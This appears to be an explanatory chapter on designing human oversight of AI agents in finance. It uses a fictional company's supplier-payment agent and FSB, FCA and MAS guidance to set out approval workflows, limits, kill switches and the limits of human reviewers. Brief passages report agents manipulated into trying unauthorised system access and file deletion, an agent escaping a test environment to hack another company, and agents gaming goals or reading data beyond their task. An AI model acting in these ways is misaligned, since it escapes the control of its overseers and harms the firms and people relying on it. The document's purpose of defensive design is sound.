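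Having two people review the same batch gives a rough estimate of how many errors they missed, without the need to plant any. If one accountant finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists, the first has caught six of the second's 10, or 60%. The batch therefore probably contains about 20 errors (12 ÷ 0.6). The accountants found 16 between them, so about four remain. This assumes that they work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. If both overlook the same kinds of error, the true total is higher.

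### Whether approval only gives someone to blame

If reviewers catch so few errors, their signatures may mainly protect other people. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator closest to an automated system similarly absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

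Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. In his view, the requirement also makes faulty systems look acceptable and shifts responsibility away from the officials who chose them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that organisations tend to use AI only for tasks it does very well, which makes the remaining errors very hard to detect.

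This objection applies to much of Brackwell's work. If the company asked one accounting manager to approve 8,000 entries a month at a few seconds each, every mistake would carry the manager's name, but not the names of the people who bought the system and set the pace.

One reply is that blame can be fair if the reviewer had a real chance to find the error. Leiske v. Kidd differs from Elish's pattern in this respect. Although the judge made the lawyer who signed the brief pay and spared his firm, the lawyer had the authority and the means to read the cases he cited. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out conditions for this kind of oversight. Reviewers should know that they may override the system, train on cases known to be wrong, have the relevant information when they decide, and suffer no career penalty for slowing the work down. Hardly any of these conditions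 would hold for the accounting manager with 8,000 entries.

Another response is to spread the power to intervene across several people and teams. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that evaluates job applicants from interview transcripts, which are less accurate for some applicants than for others. The person who deals with an applicant can ignore the evaluation. A second group, which looks for patterns across applicants, can switch the evaluation off, as can a compliance team, which also proposes repairs. The person dealing with individual applicants is then no longer held responsible for a fault that is visible only across many cases.

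Green would require an institution to show that its proposed oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and to open that evidence to public review. A private company could meet the first requirement by planting errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch before it relies on their review. Such a test also changes who is responsible. If Brackwell's controller knows that reviewers catch 14% of errors of a certain kind and lets the system run anyway, the controller can't reasonably blame the accountant who approves the next such error.

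These replies are convincing for the few large estimates and contracts that someone has time to examine. They are much weaker for thousands of small approvals, because authority and training don't give a person enough time to review them all. Brackwell therefore holds accountants responsible only for the entries they review. The controller and the risk manager who approved the threshold are responsible for the entries the system posts by itself.

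## Approving the actions of AI agents

A wrong payment by an AI agent is usually much harder to correct than a wrong journal entry. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance for a UK financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), draws a similar distinction. In its view, AI becomes more significant "when it moves from supporting action to taking action" (quoted by the law firm Freshfields, 2026).

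### What changes when AI acts

Suppose Brackwell uses an agent to pay suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery note, emails the supplier about any difference, updates the records and makes the payment. It handles 1,000 invoices a month and takes about 15 steps on each, or about 15,000 steps a month.

Small errors accumulate when an AI agent takes many steps. If an agent processes each invoice in 15 steps, gets each step right 99.5% of the time and never corrects itself, it makes at least one mistake on about 7% of invoices. Agents can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. At the same error rate, only 37% of 200-step tasks would be free of mistakes. These figures are pessimistic, because agents notice and repair some of their errors. But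 an early mistake can be hard to see by the end. If the agent picks the wrong supplier from two with similar names at the third step, the payment it proposes at the fifteenth will match the wrong supplier's record.

Steps that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent allowed to update supplier records and pay known accounts could act on a forged email, change a supplier's bank details on Monday, and pay the new account as a known one on Tuesday. Brackwell's rule about phoning the supplier prevents this only if the payment system records when the details changed.

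Agents also work fast. If this one paid the wrong people just under $13,300 every ten seconds, the total would pass Brackwell's performance materiality of $3.75 million in 47 minutes. A clerk who misunderstood the rules in the same way might make a dozen payments in that time.

Besides making payments, an agent could take other actions that are hard to undo, such as emailing confidential prices to a competitor or deleting a file that has no backup. Companies can sometimes delay an action to give people time to catch mistakes. Brackwell's payment system, for example, holds the day's payments until 4 p.m. and then sends them together, so someone who notices a mistake at noon can still cancel the payment.

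### One supplier payment, step by step

An approval step works only if the agent can't get around it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The Express Tribune reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

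Telling the agent to ask before it pays is therefore not enough. Brackwell prevents the agent from accessing the login details for its payment system, so the agent can only request a payment. The Financial Stability Board suggested this kind of restriction in its June 2026 draft.

In this example, a supplier has billed Brackwell $40,000 for 100 pumps and offers a 2% discount for payment by Friday.

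1. On Monday at 10 a.m. the agent submits a request to pay $39,200. The request gives the supplier, bank account, invoice number and payment date.
2. Separate software, which follows fixed rules, holds the payment. It checks that nobody has already paid the invoice and that the bank account has not changed. It then looks up the amount in the delegation of authority and sends the request to the accounting manager, whose limit is $50,000. The agent cannot choose who approves its requests.
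3. The accounting manager sees the amount, the account, the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery note. The software takes these from the company's records, not from the agent's summary. The screen also offers alternatives, which are to pay only for the pumps that have arrived, to wait until the end of the month and lose the discount, or to refuse.
4. The delivery note lists only 95 pumps, so the manager chooses to pay for those. They cost $38,000, or $37,240 after the discount. The software cancels the first request and prepares a new one for the lower amount, which the manager approves. A manager who typed in a different figure would be preparing the payment as well as approving it, and a second person would have to approve it.
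5. The software calculates a code from the exact details of the payment and stores it with the approval. Before paying, the payment system calculates the code again. If even one digit of the account number has changed, the codes differ and the payment does not go out.
6. The approval works once and expires at the end of the day. If the connection fails and the agent sends the request again, the payment system recognises the used approval and does not pay twice.

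Approvals need to expire because the facts can change. A few days after a manager approves an agent's request to pay an invoice, the supplier might have cancelled the invoice, or a colleague might have paid it by hand. The approval software records what the manager saw, what they chose and which version of the agent made the request, so that an auditor can repeat the check later.

### When nobody answers

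If the accounting manager does not respond, Brackwell's system sends a reminder at 2 p.m. and passes the request to a named deputy the next morning. If there is still no response after two working days, the system cancels the request rather than treating silence as approval.

If silence counted as approval, a fraudster could send a false invoice just before a holiday, and managers would soon learn that ignoring a request had the same effect as approving it. Cancelling an unanswered request avoids these problems but could cost Brackwell the $800 discount. That is more than the expected loss from paying the $39,200 unchecked, which is only $196 if 0.5% of such payments are wrong and the company never recovers the money. Naming a deputy is an easy way to avoid losing most of the discounts.

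After a payment is refused or cancelled, the software blocks every payment against that invoice until a person reopens it. This prevents the agent from making the same payment in amounts below the $13,300 threshold.

Doing nothing is sometimes riskier than acting. If another agent suspects that an outgoing payment is fraudulent, the money could leave while the agent waits for permission to stop it. Brackwell lets that agent freeze the payment immediately and has a person decide whether to release it. For each type of action, the company should decide in advance what the agent does if nobody answers, based on whether a mistaken action or a mistaken delay would be easier to correct.

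### Four ways to approve an agent's work

A person can approve each action, approve a plan, set limits in advance or review the work afterwards. The table compares these options for Brackwell's payment agent, with the reviewer's time priced at $80 an hour. The first two rows show two ways of approving each action.

| What the person does | Items a month | Time and cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
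| Approves every step | 15,000 | 125 hours at 30 seconds each, $10,000 | Nobody can check much in 30 seconds |
| Approves every payment | 1,000 | 500 hours at half an hour each, $40,000 | It costs the most and delays routine payments |
| Approves a daily plan of 50 payments | 20 | 20 hours at an hour each, $1,600 | Each payment gets just over a minute, and the facts may change afterwards |
| Sets limits and approves the exceptions | 120 | 60 hours at half an hour each, $4,800 | A wrong payment within the limits goes out unseen |
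| Reviews a sample afterwards | 60 | 30 hours at half an hour each, $2,400 | The money may already be gone |

Approving every step is probably the worst option. In Anthropic's test of approval requests, people blocked hardly any dangerous commands after the fiftieth request, which someone spending 30 seconds on each step would reach in 25 minutes. Most of the 15,000 steps only read or compare documents, so Brackwell can let the agent take them without approval if it limits which documents the agent can open.

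A daily plan lets the manager see payments side by side, so three payments to one supplier that each look normal might stand out together. But the manager could miss a false invoice among 49 good ones, or the agent could meet something unexpected and depart from the plan. If a supplier emails new bank details at noon, the morning's approval should not cover a payment to the new account. The software has to compare each payment with the approved list and refer any difference to the manager.

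Setting limits moves most of the human work to an earlier stage. Brackwell lets the agent pay without asking if the supplier is known, the bank account has not changed for 90 days, the invoice matches the order and the delivery, and the amount is at most $13,300. Of the 1,000 payments, 880 qualify. Another 90 are too large, 20 go to new or changed accounts, and 10 don't match the documents. These 120 payments produce about six requests a day, which a person has time to read.

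Brackwell also caps the agent's unapproved payments at $200,000 a day. The 880 payments average $3,000 each and total about $132,000 a day, so the cap leaves room for busy days. It also keeps one day of runaway payments below the clearly trivial threshold of $250,000, although a loss of that size would still matter. No limit will stop every wrong payment. If a repair firm adds a few hours to its bill and a careless site manager confirms them, the agent pays the invoice because it matches the paperwork.

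In an example from the Financial Stability Board, a bank's analysts approve every fraud-detection rule that an AI agent proposes. This is also approval in advance. A rule is short enough to study and, unlike a single supplier payment, it can be tested first. An analyst could run it on last month's payments to see how many honest customers it would have blocked.

Reviewing actions afterwards works best when the company can reverse them. It can also reveal behaviour that the result alone doesn't show. The draft says that judging an agent means asking whether it acted appropriately as well as whether it reached its goal, and it recommends looking for agents that open more data than their task requires. If Brackwell's agent paid the right amount but also read the payroll records, a reviewer would find this only in the log of its steps.

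Brackwell combines limits, approval of exceptions and a monthly sample. Together these take 90 hours a month and cost $7,200, less than a fifth of what it would cost to approve every payment properly.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The draft of June 2026 lists six common forms of human oversight, which a firm can combine:

| Form | What it means | Use for Brackwell's payment agent |
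|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision | The accounting manager or someone more senior approves each of the 120 exceptions |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person steps in from time to time or when necessary | The accounting team watches the other 880 payments |
| Human-in-command | People decide how much freedom the AI has | The controller and a risk manager set the limits |
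| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps people with the monitoring | A second system alerts the team to unusual payments |
| Kill switch | A person can stop or restrict the AI | The controller can block all payments while the agent continues to prepare requests |
| Contestability | People affected can appeal to a person | A supplier can ask an accountant why the agent has not paid |

A kill switch should stop the agent and cancel its pending payments and any unused approvals. Otherwise, if the controller stops the agent at 3 p.m., payments it has already submitted could still go out at 4 p.m.

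The Financial Stability Board suggested giving each AI agent its own identifier, listing the actions that are prohibited or need human approval, and keeping a trail of transactions. For agents that handle money, it suggested requiring human approval or authorisation by two people above a certain value. It did not specify that value, so each firm has to set its own.

The draft also accepted that machines may do most of the monitoring as agents multiply, as long as people remain accountable. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the international organisation of securities regulators (IOSCO) reported in May 2026 that some members were experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses another. A second AI system, like a second human reviewer, would help Brackwell only if its weaknesses differed from those of the first.

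The FSB's consultation drew responses from industry bodies such as the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026). The final report, published on 15 October 2026, contains 12 voluntary practices that firms can adapt to their size and risks, according to DIGIT. The law firm Skadden, summarising the draft in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expected the practices to influence supervisors even though they set no new international standard.

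The final report is firmer about agents than the draft, which suggested human approval "at appropriate checkpoints", such as before high-risk actions. According to The Express Tribune, the final report says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and calls for more intensive oversight where the risk is higher. Written triggers are easier to enforce because an auditor can check whether every payment to a new bank account was approved, but would struggle to judge whether a checkpoint was "appropriate".

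#### Why agents are not "synthetic employees"

The June draft also recommended adapting human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final report drops this advice. It says instead that agents do not reason like people and "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

The comparison with employees was useful in some ways because an agent, like a new clerk, needs an identity, limited access and someone responsible for its work. But managers trust a clerk partly for reasons that do not apply to software. If Brackwell tells a clerk that no invoice may become overdue, the clerk understands not to achieve this by paying disputed bills or changing due dates, but an agent might do either. A clerk's good record is also some evidence of how they will perform next month. An agent's record may not be, because a supplier can replace the model behind it overnight.

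For the same reason, Brackwell does not give the agent its own row in the delegation of authority. The agent acts within limits that the controller and the risk manager have approved and are accountable for.

### The FCA and the Monetary Authority of Singapore

The FCA set out its expectations on 24 November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that the FCA's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the system. They must understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, in real time and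 under stress.

The emphasis is therefore on responsibility and controls more than on sign-off for each action. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers and has described good and poor practice.

Firms must also prepare for customers who use their own agents. Suppose a farmer's agent asks Brackwell's London branch to release £8,000 of an agreed loan to a seed merchant. A loan officer can check that the loan has £8,000 left, but not whether the farmer wanted the seed. The branch would have to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the farmer has consented to and what the agent may do. According to Albu, the FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents at all, and what liabilities they would take on. The farmer's approval is the one that matters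 here, and the branch might ask for it directly before releasing money to a new payee.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. The draft covers all financial institutions and includes AI agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, judge how material each use is by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it, and apply controls in proportion to that materiality, including human oversight. An agent that makes payments by itself should score higher on reliance than one that only drafts them, even if both use the same model. Institutions would have 12 months to adapt once the guidelines were final.

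### Is a person in each loop worth having?

Some regulators doubt that human approval deserves the weight companies give it. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

Financial firms had raised similar doubts at meetings with the Bank of England. Its *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) records that the rise of agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants also thought that their usual way of validating models, which depends on understanding how inputs lead to outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread.

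The experiments on reviewers give this side a good deal of support. Brackwell's software applies the $200,000 cap to every payment, while a person who approves payments one at a time may tire and miss most of the errors. The approvals could even do harm if senior managers set looser limits because they assume someone is checking.

Other regulators worry more that people will check too little. The European Banking Authority has been meeting national regulators to ensure that bankers adequately oversee the work they hand to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). This includes repetitive tasks in middle and back offices, where banks hope to cut staff. Adequate oversight need not mean approving every action, so a bank might satisfy the authority with limits and careful sampling. But it would still need enough people who understand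 the work to check the samples.

Accountability also mostly takes effect after the damage, whereas approval comes before it. Disciplining a senior manager does not recover $900,000 paid to a fraudster, but a phone call before the payment might have prevented the loss. Preset limits also apply beforehand, but they cover only what someone has foreseen. For example, Brackwell's agent might settle an invoice dispute by promising the supplier next year's orders, which breaks no limit on payments. The company can reduce this risk by listing what the agent may do and sending everything else to a person, but that person must then be available.

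The Financial Stability Board's call in October for approval triggers is compatible with the doubts one of its executives expressed in May, provided the triggers select few enough actions for people to examine properly. The disagreement over what to do when more actions need approval is harder to resolve. If Brackwell's agent handled ten times as many invoices, it would produce 1,200 exceptions a month, and reviewing them would take 600 hours, the working time of nearly four people. Someone who puts accountability first would probably widen the agent's limits and hold the controller responsible for the result, while someone who puts approval first would hire reviewers or slow the agent down.

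Brackwell could handle different kinds of exceptions differently. It could widen the limits for large payments to long-standing suppliers, who would probably return an overpayment or deduct it from the next bill. Payments to new or changed bank accounts are harder to recover, and at ten times the volume there would be 200 of them a month. Approving all 200 would take 100 hours and cost $8,000 a month, which Brackwell would recover by stopping one fraudulent $8,000 payment a month.
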